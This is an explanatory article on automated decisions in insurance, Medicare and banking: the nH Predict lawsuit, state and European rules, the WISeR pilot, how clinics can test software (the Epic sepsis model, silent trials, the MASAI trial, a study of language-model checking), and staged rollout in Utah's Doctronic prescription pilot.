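UnitedHealth denies the central allegations. It told Healthcare Dive that it does not use nH Predict to decide coverage, and that it bases those decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the member's plan. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) admits that the company did not cover the services Lokken received after the denial, but denies that the software sets coverage, that staff had to follow its predictions, and that its error rate is 90%.

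No court has yet decided who is right. In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims but let two proceed, for breach of contract and for breach of the duty of good faith that American law reads into contracts. He relied on UnitedHealth's coverage documents, which said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made claim decisions and didn't mention AI. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) holds that a court could settle these two claims by reading those documents. The plaintiffs hadn't finished Medicare's long appeals process, which the law normally requires before a lawsuit. Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances* reports that Tunheim waived this requirement because he found further appeals would be futile and the plaintiffs had suffered irreparable injury.

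The two surviving claims concern whether UnitedHealth broke a promise about who makes coverage decisions, not whether an insurer may use software to refuse care. An insurer whose documents openly reserved the right to let software decide might not have faced either claim.

In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians, what savings the company expected from buying naviHealth, and how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the program. UnitedHealth doesn't have to produce the source code or the underlying rules and data. The *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) expressly defers the question of whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. It also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after the company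 began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing fits the plaintiffs' account but does not establish whether the software, new staff instructions or something else caused the rise.

As of UnitedHealth's answer of 4 September 2026, the court had not certified a class, so the case still covered only the named plaintiffs. In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for certification and estimated that the case would be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. Both dates may slip because on 1 September the magistrate judge gave the plaintiffs' experts another month and, in a *Scheduling Order* (2026), asked the parties to propose extensions to the other deadlines.

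### Why the share of reversed denials is not the error rate

The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict comes from a lawsuit. In the complaint, the figure is the share of appealed denials that insurers or judges reverse, and the plaintiffs plead it "upon information and belief", a formula lawyers use for facts they can't yet prove. Even if the figure is right, we can't calculate an error rate from it, because nobody has checked the denials that patients didn't appeal.

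HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that in 2023, patients across all Medicare Advantage plans appealed about 12% of denials and that more than 80% of those appeals succeeded. Of every 1,000 denials, patients appealed about 120 and won about 96. The share of denials that were wrong could therefore be anywhere from 9.6%, if the 880 unappealed denials were all correct, to 97.6%, if they were all wrong.

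lowest possible share = appeal rate × reversal rate = 0.12 × 0.80 = 9.6%

highest possible share = lowest share + (1 − appeal rate) = 9.6% + 88% = 97.6%

With the complaint's own numbers, a 90% reversal rate and a 0.2% appeal rate, the share of denials that were wrong could be anywhere from 0.2% to almost 100%. The appeal rate also isn't for Medicare Advantage. The complaint took it from a KFF analysis of Affordable Care Act marketplace plans, which mostly serve younger people.

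The true figures are probably well inside these ranges, but it is hard to say where. Patients with strong cases and helpful doctors are more likely to appeal, so the unappealed denials may well contain fewer mistakes. But a confused 88-year-old with no family nearby may not appeal even a blatant mistake. An appeal may also succeed because the doctor sent in a missing scan, even though the first reviewer's decision was reasonable given the papers she had. An error rate for the program would also have to include wrong approvals, which patients don't appeal.

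The reversal figures also do little to single out nH Predict. According to the same newsletter, federal investigators found that about 95% of appealed denials of skilled-nursing stays ended in approval, against 97% for requests that naviHealth processed. If nearly all appealed denials are overturned, something is wrong with how Medicare Advantage plans in general refuse nursing care, whether or not they use this program. To estimate the real error rate, an insurer would need independent clinicians to review afresh a random sample of all its denials, most of which nobody appealed.

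### State laws on medical refusals

California wrote the asymmetric rule into law with SB 1120, the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025. It forbids software to "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity, which only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may determine. An insurer's tool must also consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and it can't rely solely on group data. A program that worked as the plaintiffs say nH Predict does would have trouble meeting that last condition. The ban on delay is also valuable because it covers software that leaves requests waiting without refusing them.

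Other states have passed similar laws, but their wording differs in important ways. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make an adverse determination "wholly or partly". Nebraska prohibits only denials based solely on an algorithm, so an insurer could arguably comply by having a doctor glance at the software's recommendation and agree. Arizona requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent judgement, and Maryland has a rule close to California's. None of these rules guarantees a careful review, and a lawsuit against the insurer Cigna alleges that its doctors signed batches of denials at about one a second.

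State laws also leave out many patients. Federal law largely shields employers from these laws if they pay their workers' medical bills themselves. It also displaces most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so SB 1120 would probably not have protected someone in Lokken's position even in California. Under a 2024 federal rule, AI should not be the sole basis for denying care in Medicare Advantage plans, as Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes.

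### Medicare's WISeR model

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, rarely required prior authorisation until January 2026. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, then began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. One private contractor in each state uses AI to review requests for services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and steroid injections for back pain. CMS excluded emergency care and treatments that would be seriously risky to delay, which is roughly consistent with the four tests.

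Only a licensed clinician may recommend that Medicare refuse to pay. A doctor can skip prior authorisation, but the contractor then reviews the claim after treatment, when a refusal could leave the patient with the bill.

The contractors' pay works against the safeguard. CMS gives them a percentage of the savings from denied claims and says it will penalise inappropriate decisions and high appeal rates, according to HPPR's *As AI becomes part of traditional Medicare reviews, Oklahomans worry they’ll lose* (2026). HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* puts the share at up to 25%, so refusing one skin substitute at the 2024 average price could earn a contractor as much as $5,300. The newsletter also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". The asymmetric rule rests on the assumption that human reviewers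 will refuse less readily than a machine would, but this payment scheme gives their employer a reason to want them to refuse more readily. A penalty for high appeal rates won't fully correct this incentive if most patients don't appeal.

WISeR reduced treatment. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared the six states with the rest of the country, before the launch and in the six months after it. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) reports that steroid injections into the spine fell by 15.0% and the other targeted services by 19.5%. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* adds that services that didn't need authorisation showed no significant change, which makes it more likely that WISeR caused the drop. But the study can't distinguish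 wasteful care from necessary care, and a programme that refused patients at random would also have reduced the totals.

The complaints are mostly about delay. According to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, an Ohio urology executive estimated that requests took two weeks, although the proposed time under the model is 72 hours. In CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026), an Oklahoma cattle farmer describes spending ten hours on the road to get one injection. His clinic wanted him back a third time to fill in a form, and he hasn't gone. No clinician refused him anything at that point, so he would not appear in any count of denials. Doctors in Washington said that appeals could take weeks, according to Fu's *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers* (2026).

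Frustrated patients and doctors are more likely to talk to reporters than satisfied ones, so we can't tell from these accounts how common the delays are. CMS's actions suggest that the delays aren't isolated. Records obtained by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that sued for them, indicate that within three months the agency had asked at least four of the six contractors for explanations or plans to correct their failings. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *CMS Slaps Its Own A.I. Contractor in Controversial WISeR Program* reports that CMS later ordered Virtix Health, the contractor in Washington, to submit a correction plan because it had missed review deadlines.

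Cohere Health, the contractor in Texas, says it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to deny care, which is exactly the asymmetric rule. Yet officials estimated that only 62% of Texas requests were approved on the first attempt. Some of the other 38% presumably lacked a document or deserved refusal, but keeping software from making the decision did little to help the patients who deserved approval.

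According to National Law Review's *Willy Wonka and WISeR* (2026), CMS has since added an exemption from review, which doctors can qualify for by winning approval for 90% of at least ten requests. It begins in Washington in July 2026. Ten requests is a small sample, since a doctor whose requests deserve approval only 75% of the time would still have about a one-in-four chance of getting at least nine of ten approved.

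WISeR's future is uncertain. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before launching it. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that a House committee voted in June to cut off the programme's funding. A committee vote isn't law, though, and the pilot was still running in the autumn. CMS reportedly plans to extend it to cancer services and MRI scans, which are much worse candidates for the pilot than back injections because a cancer can spread while a request waits for review.

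### Automated decisions in European and British law

Unlike the American rules, which cover particular kinds of insurance, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to every sector. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The exceptions are narrower for health data and other sensitive data. An organisation that relies on the contract or consent exception must let the person put their case, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

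Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated approvals as well as refusals, so a system that may approve applications but not refuse them is still covered. A bank that grants loans automatically is making decisions with legal effects and needs an exception, as it would if it refused them automatically.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company could try to avoid it by having an employee press the last button. The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's likelihood of repaying, and a lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, neither company would have been responsible under Article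 22, because SCHUFA would have made no decision and the lender's decision wasn't solely automated.

The ruling depends on how much weight the score carried, which is also the central question in the nH Predict dispute. If a European insurer almost always followed a program's predicted discharge date, a patient could argue that the prediction was the decision, even if a doctor signed the letter. The court didn't say how strongly a lender must draw on a score for the ruling to apply, so a lender that departs from the score in 5% of cases can't be sure whether it is covered.

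Britain has loosened its version of the rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in British law. The Act's provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now generally use software alone to make significant decisions, without having to meet one of the old exceptions, if they inform people and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Decisions that use health data or other sensitive data are still more tightly restricted, so a British lender gains much more freedom than a clinic. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no human had "meaningful" involvement, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

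The EU may move partly in the same direction. The AI omnibus of July 2026 did not change Article 22, but a separate European Commission proposal from November 2025 would reword it to let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision.

The British safeguards work only if the person affected reads the notice, suspects a mistake and asks for a review. A small business that loses a loan will often do that. But Medicare Advantage patients appealed only about one denial in eight, even though the denials concerned their own medical care and most of the appeals succeeded.

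## Testing the system before anyone relies on it

Once a clinic has decided which renewals its software may handle alone, it has to find out how well the software handles them. It usually has a sales demonstration and the provider's test results, neither of which involved the clinic's patients. It can get better evidence in three steps, each slower and more expensive than the last. The clinic first runs the software on its old cases, then runs it on live cases while nobody sees the output, and finally compares cases that staff handled with and without the software.

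### Past cases

The clinic could take last year's renewal requests, give the software only what each record contained on the day of the request, and compare its answers with what the doctors decided and how the patients fared. This is cheap and can't hurt anyone. The clinic can also add more of the cases it worries about, such as patients who have become pregnant, which might come up only a few times in a month of live work.

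Tests on past cases can easily include information recorded after the decision being tested. If a doctor stopped a drug in June because of kidney trouble, software that can read the June entry will appear better at assessing the May request than it would have been in May.

Something like this probably made a widely used sepsis model look better than it was. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic records to American hospitals, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, checked it against the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. Of their 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of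 these, or 67%, according to a press summary from NHLBI, the US government's heart and lung institute.

The model also sent alerts on 18% of all stays, or about 6,900. Of these, 843 involved sepsis, so staff had to look at roughly eight patients to find one with sepsis, and doctors had often identified that patient already. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the researchers' conclusion that the model identifies "only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician".

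Researchers often summarise the performance of such a model by its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scoring would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would have an AUC of 1. The 2021 study found an AUC of 0.63, substantially worse than Epic had reported.

Part of the gap comes from how each side defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considers too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The model also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so the model's measured accuracy partly reflected the doctor's own judgment. A fair test counts only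 the alerts that come before the doctor's first response.

The model's accuracy also varied widely between hospitals, so a good result at one was weak evidence that it would work well at another. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside evaluations with AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tracked it across 227,091 patient encounters at four American health systems. It outperformed the old version at all four, with AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92. But at a setting that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. To find one case that would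 begin within the next 12 hours, staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts.

Hospitals still need to test the new version locally. The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so Michigan would have missed more of its patients if it had copied Emory's setting. The researchers also had to leave out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because the model gives no reliable prediction in the first hour unless a blood count is available. A hospital that looked only at the AUC would overlook those patients. As of August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model, while 95 organisations, with a total of 731 hospitals, used the new one.

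Testing new software on old records can't settle every question about it. A bank knows whether its borrowers repaid, but it can't know whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid if the software had approved her loan. Old records also don't show whether the software will get its information in time to use it. A blood test dated 3 March may have reached the clinic's system at four in the afternoon, after the software would have made its decision at noon.

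### Silent trials

In a *silent trial*, the organisation runs the system on live cases without letting its output influence anyone's decisions. The clinic's doctors would renew prescriptions as usual while the software recorded what it would have done. Its inputs would include the late blood tests, empty fields and new drug names that occur in real use. If the system sends alerts, the hospital also learns before launch how many each ward would get on a Monday morning.

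Suppose the clinic handles 8,000 requests during the 20-day trial, and the software and the doctors disagree on 240 of them. Either could be wrong, so a pharmacist who doesn't know which answer came from the software could judge each disagreement. She might find the software wrong in 140 and the doctor wrong in 100. She should also read a sample of the 7,760 requests where the software and the doctors agreed, because software trained on these doctors' past decisions may well repeat their mistakes.

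The pharmacist will eventually find a dangerous interaction that the software flagged and the doctor missed. She has to tell the doctor, so the clinic needs someone to read the disagreements the same day and step in when a patient is at risk. The clinic should record each intervention, since the test is no longer silent in those cases.

A silent trial doesn't show how staff will react to the output. Doctors may accept a wrong draft because it looks finished, or ignore a correct alert because the previous ten were false. How often reviewers catch errors may matter more to patients than a small difference in the software's accuracy.

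A silent trial is much easier to arrange before staff depend on a system. Wong and colleagues would have liked to run both versions of the sepsis model silently in their 2026 study, but the hospitals already relied on sepsis alerts for patient care. So the new version sent the alerts and only the old one ran silently.

That may have made the new version look better than it was. The researchers counted a patient as having sepsis only if, among other criteria, doctors had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and the alert can then count as a correct prediction. The researchers think the effect was limited, because recorded sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels and the hospitals changed nothing else about how they handled alerts. Another hospital could test a new version without showing its alerts to doctors while the old one stays in use,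 though the old version's alerts would still affect what doctors did.

### A controlled comparison in use

To learn whether the software helps patients, an organisation has to let staff use it. Many organisations launch it and count incidents, but a count is hard to interpret. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this argument about self-driving cars in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. A company whose cars drive more miles on harder roads will report more crashes, even if its cars are no worse. A clinic that compares January with June has a similar problem, because its winter patients are sicker. Random assignment avoids this because the two groups then differ only by chance and in whether staff used the software.

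The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in south-west Sweden tested an AI system for breast cancer screening on a scale that few organisations could match. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their scans. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure. In the control group, two radiologists read each scan, which is standard in European screening. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored up to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious spots on the riskier scans, and the radiologists were told to read each scan without the marks before looking at them.

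Radiologists made every decision to call a woman back for more tests. They were told to recall women the system rated at the very highest risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, yet they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women in this group. Software acting on the score alone would have recalled about 400 more. The system failed to analyse 342 scans, which went through the standard procedure instead.

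| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Using AI support, the radiologists found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost no extra false alarms. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, so finding more isn't automatically good. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round.

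*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. That is 12% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it narrowly passed. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports "Fewer missed cancer cases", which is true of the count, but a difference of 11 cancers could easily be due to chance. A hospital short of radiologists still has a good reason to adopt the procedure if it does as well as double reading with little more than half the work.

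The trial tested a specific procedure, so a hospital that changes the procedure can't rely on the result. The trial provides no evidence for letting the software clear low-risk scans alone, because at least one radiologist was supposed to read every scan. It also can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the marks. All the scans came from one maker's machines, in a country that recalls few women, and the trial used version 1.7.0 of the software. The main result appeared in January 2026, three years after the last woman joined. Providers rarely leave software unchanged for that long, and later updates need their own checks.

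Among roughly the first 80,000 women in the trial, radiologists with AI support found 20% more cancers than those in the control group, and 29% more over the whole trial. Only a test in use could have shown this difference. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have got better at working with the system and come to trust it more. This is only a guess, and the difference may be partly due to chance. But if staff do need a year to learn a tool, a short trial will underestimate its benefit. Growing trust could also make staff less careful.

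A clinic that can't recruit 100,000 people for a trial can still choose at random, for each renewal, whether the doctor sees the software's draft. In a few weeks it would learn whether the drafts save time or change doctors' decisions, but almost nothing about rare harms.

### How much work is left for the reviewers

MASAI saved work because the hospital could use the risk score to decide which scans needed a second reader. An office that uses a language model to read contracts or filings needs a similar signal, or its staff will have to check everything.

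In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) tried to measure this in July 2026 with six kinds of financial work: extracting fields from fund documents, screening names against a list, reconciling balances, classifying clients under EU rules, summarising a filing, and comparing several filings. He ran each on four language models in three set-ups. In the plain set-up, the model just did the task. In the second, it also had to cite its source, state its confidence in each item and decline when the document gave no answer. In the third, it then reread and corrected its own work. He ran each of the 72 combinations three times, producing 5,093 scored items.

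He judged every combination by two standards. To pass as a demonstration, it had to get everything right once, on one case. To pass as fit for production, it had to meet four criteria:

- *Accuracy*: at least 99% of items correct over all cases and repeats.
- *Reproducibility*: the same input gives the same output each time.
- *Groundedness*: at least 95% of the passages it cites really occur in the source.
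- *Detectability*: its stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of at least 0.70.

Of the 72 combinations, 57 passed the demonstration and 32 met the production standard. Of the 25 that passed only the demonstration, 22 failed on accuracy, 15 on detectability, eight on reproducibility and six on groundedness, many of them on more than one. Three failed on reproducibility alone, so they would have passed even a long accuracy test that ran each case only once.

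A single demonstration can mislead. One model scored 93% across all six tasks but 32% on reconciling balances. It was right about half the time on whether a balance reconciled, which is no better than guessing, and much less often on the size of the discrepancy. A manager who watched it answer one of these yes-or-no questions would have had about an even chance of seeing it succeed.

Ahuja then estimated how much of the output a person would have to check to leave no more than 1% of items wrong. The reviewer starts with the items with the lowest model confidence and stops at a cut-off. Ahuja set the cut-off using half the cases and tested it on the other half, as an office would after a pilot.

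| Set-up | Items correct | Output to check | Runs within the 1% limit | Time per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96.2% | 100% | 20 of 20 | 9.7 seconds |
| Citations and stated confidence | 94.8% | 49% | 17 of 20 | 11.9 seconds |
| The same, plus self-checking | 94.8% | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22.1 seconds |

With the plain set-up, reviewers have to check every item because they have no basis for skipping any. Adding citations and stated confidence cuts the checking roughly in half, to about 490 of every 1,000 items, without making the model more accurate. This estimate assumes that reviewers catch every error in the items they check, which real reviewers don't.

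The 49% saving is also less secure than it looks, because with citations and confidence, more than 1% of items stayed wrong in three of the 20 combinations. Ahuja says that only self-checking broke the 1% limit, but by his own counts it met the limit in 16 combinations, hardly fewer than the 17 for citations and confidence. The confidence signal was also weak, with an average AUC of 0.63 in the second set-up and 0.65 in the third, both below the 0.70 he requires for production.

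Ahuja, a single independent author, chose the thresholds based on his own view of what a regulated firm needs. More combinations might have passed with an accuracy threshold of 95% instead of 99%. A script wrote the documents for four of the six tasks, and they were tidier than real ones. On the two tasks with genuine filings, none of the 24 combinations met the production standard, so all 32 passes came from artificial documents. An office with scanned, badly formatted contracts would probably get worse results. Six tasks and four models also can't represent every product, so the exact percentages are only a first estimate.

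He also reports that one entry in his answer key was wrong, a mistake anyone building such a test could make. Two models lost marks for answering correctly, while a third looked perfect because it made the same mistake. His automatic checks missed the error, and he found it only because a result looked implausible. An organisation should therefore have someone recheck the key whenever a model disagrees with it, and check some of the answers where they agree.

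### Who requires these tests

American banks have tested their models under official guidance since 2011, when the Federal Reserve issued a letter known as SR 11-7, which banks came to treat almost as a rule. The letter called for people independent of a model's developers to validate the model, on the reasonable view that developers are poor judges of their own work.

The Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced their earlier guidance on model risk in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), banks should generally still validate a model before first using it. If they need it urgently, they can start sooner but should consider limiting its use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance also keeps the idea of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective,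 and have the standing to get changes made. A bank that buys a model should validate it too, even if the provider keeps the code secret, for instance by comparing its predictions with actual outcomes.

The new guidance is looser in other ways. It is expressly not enforceable, and supervisors won't criticise a bank just for departing from it, though they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, whereas the old version applied to all banks, as Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes.

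The guidance also leaves out generative AI, which includes language models, and AI agents, because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a bank's credit-scoring model but not the tools Ahuja tested. It also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so a calculation like Robodebt's averaging wouldn't count as a model. Banks must still decide on suitable controls for whatever the guidance omits. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies planned to ask for public comment on AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

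Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, sets requirements for federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Coverage depends on how an agency uses the system, so a language model that recommends whether to grant a benefit can be covered, even though the banking guidance doesn't cover a bank's language model.

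Before using such a system, an agency must run tests that reflect the results it expects in real use, write an impact assessment, and get a review from someone who didn't develop the system. If the provider won't share its code or data, the agency has to test the system by giving it cases and examining its answers. Unlike the banking guidance, the memorandum binds agencies, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement or exempt a small pilot.

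Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply these practices to high-impact systems or stop using them. It is unclear how many actually did so, because agencies largely report on their own compliance. Lin and colleagues' distinction between compliance records and evaluation applies here too. An agency that records its pre-deployment testing as complete may have run a three-month silent trial or tried a few dozen easy cases.

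## Setting the stages and the conditions for moving between them

Tests give a clinic some idea of how well its software works, but seldom enough confidence to hand over all 400 daily renewals at once. The clinic can start with a limited deployment and later add patients, add types of case, or let the software act with less review.

### Why to widen one thing at a time

The error rate can rise as a clinic adds patients, even if nobody changes the software. The first people to sign up for a new service are probably comfortable with technology and have fairly simple records, while later patients may have twelve prescriptions and three specialists. Adding a new type of case also introduces new kinds of mistakes. For example, metformin, a common diabetes drug, can be dangerous for patients with failing kidneys, so the software has to find a recent kidney test and read it correctly.

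Reducing review doesn't change the software's error rate, but it lets more errors through. Suppose the software gets 1% of drafts wrong and the doctors who sign them catch four errors in five. At 400 prescription renewals a day, the software produces an average of four wrong drafts, and fewer than one reaches a pharmacy. If the doctors stop checking before release, all four do, so patients receive five times as many wrong renewals.

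A clinic that makes several changes at once can't tell which one caused a problem. Suppose it adds diabetes drugs, opens the service at a second site and ends prior review in the same week. The share of renewals that doctors correct then rises from 1% to 3%. Renewals for diabetes drugs may be harder to get right, the second site may keep worse records, or doctors may judge a renewal differently once it has gone out. To be safe, the clinic would have to undo all three changes, although two of them may have been harmless.

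Widening one thing at a time is slower, but a clinic with several sites can save some of that time. It can add diabetes drugs at one site, keeping prior review there, while another site ends prior review for the old drugs. This works if the sites have similar patients.

A new type of case should start at the first stage, even if the software already handles older types with little supervision. Otherwise, doctors would supervise the software less on a new drug because of its record on other drugs. For example, the software could renew blood-pressure tablets by itself while a doctor still signs every diabetes renewal.

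### What a gate has to state

The clinic's gate so far requires 2,000 checked drafts, fewer than 20 corrections and no missed drug interaction. That is better than "the system performs well", but people could still argue about it. Does a doctor who fixes a spelling mistake make a correction? Can the clinic pass in a week? A fuller version, also made up, might look like this:

| Part of the gate | The clinic's version |
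|---|---|
| Measure | Share of drafts in which a doctor changes the drug, the dose or the decision; serious missed interactions counted separately |
| Threshold | Under 1% changed, over at least 2,000 drafts; no serious missed interaction |
| Minimum time | Six weeks, even if the 2,000 drafts come sooner |
| Who decides | The medical director, in writing, after a pharmacist has read the results |
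| What sends it back | One serious missed interaction, or two weeks in a row above 2% changed |

The clinic counts serious errors separately because an average doesn't show how serious the errors are. Nineteen changes would pass the 1% threshold even if all of them were dangerous.

At 400 renewals a day, the clinic would reach 2,000 drafts in five working days. Few patients who received a wrong dose would have come back by then, and the clinic wouldn't have seen a holiday week with temporary staff. Six weeks at full volume would take about 200 hours of doctors' time, at a minute per draft. The clinic could instead start with 80 renewals a day and reach 2,000 drafts in five weeks, using about 33 hours of doctors' time.

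The person who decides whether a system moves to the next stage should have nothing to gain from approving it, which rules out a provider that charges per renewal. The conditions for moving between stages should also state that the system stays at its current stage if nobody makes a decision.

Going back a stage should be much easier than going forward. A move forward can wait for a meeting, but a duty doctor needs the authority to restore prior review the same afternoon. She also needs colleagues with time to do the reviews, and a clinic that has given its reviewers other work will be reluctant to go back.

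### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah runs a *regulatory sandbox*, a scheme in which a regulator lets a company test a product under agreed limits, sometimes with some rules waived. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy negotiates the agreements. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency that regulates the industry must also sign before a pilot is approved. In healthcare, that agency is usually the state's licensing division.

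Doctronic, a company that sells online medical advice and video visits, got the first agreement for renewing prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription database for a newer prescription, and the patient then answers questions about side effects, other drugs, allergies and recent illness. The software either recommends a 30-, 60- or 90-day renewal or sends the request to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

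Reports conflict on how much a doctor has to review first. Medical Economics (2026) reported that doctors review the first 250 renewal decisions in each drug class, while Drug Topics (2026) counted the first 250 requests overall. The contract settles it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, counts patients across the whole system:

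- *Phase one*: for the first 250 patients, a licensed physician reviews every renewal decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy.
- *Phase two*: for the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards.
- *Phase three*: physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month, analyse the escalated cases every quarter, and review the system's overall performance once a year.

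Under the signed text, physicians check every case in phase two, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the phase as a check of 10% of cases. The state can amend the plan in writing.

Whether reviews are counted by patient or by drug class makes a large difference. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs in at least nine classes, from eye drops to blood thinners. Counting by class would have required at least 2,250 reviews before the software acted alone in every class. Counting by patient gives an average of about 28 patients per class, and far fewer for the less common classes. With 250 patients and 191 drugs, some drugs could easily reach phase two before a doctor has checked a single renewal of them. Doctronic says that many patients renew several prescriptions, which adds some reviews, but probably mostly for common drugs.

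The contract also only partly sets the conditions for moving between phases. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including the share of requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it, and later how often patients and pharmacists ask for a human. But it sets no threshold for any of these measures and no minimum time in a phase. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, so it can act without a threshold, but nobody outside the office can know which result would make it do so.

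The approval rate is an odd condition for moving to the next stage, because it could rise either when the software gets better at recognising safe requests or when it becomes less careful. If the company charges for renewals, it earns more from them in both cases. Medical Economics reported a fee of $4 per renewal, which Doctronic said covered its costs.

### The first five months

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. The first physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. A second physician reviewed those cases. Either the first or the second physician found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate.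 Physicians judged 31% of the escalations overly cautious.

Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing. They know which result their employer hopes for, though that doesn't make their answers dishonest. The state has since begun an independent review. Fierce Healthcare describes the sample as small, and the pilot was still in phase one after seven months, so the percentages probably come from a few hundred cases at most.

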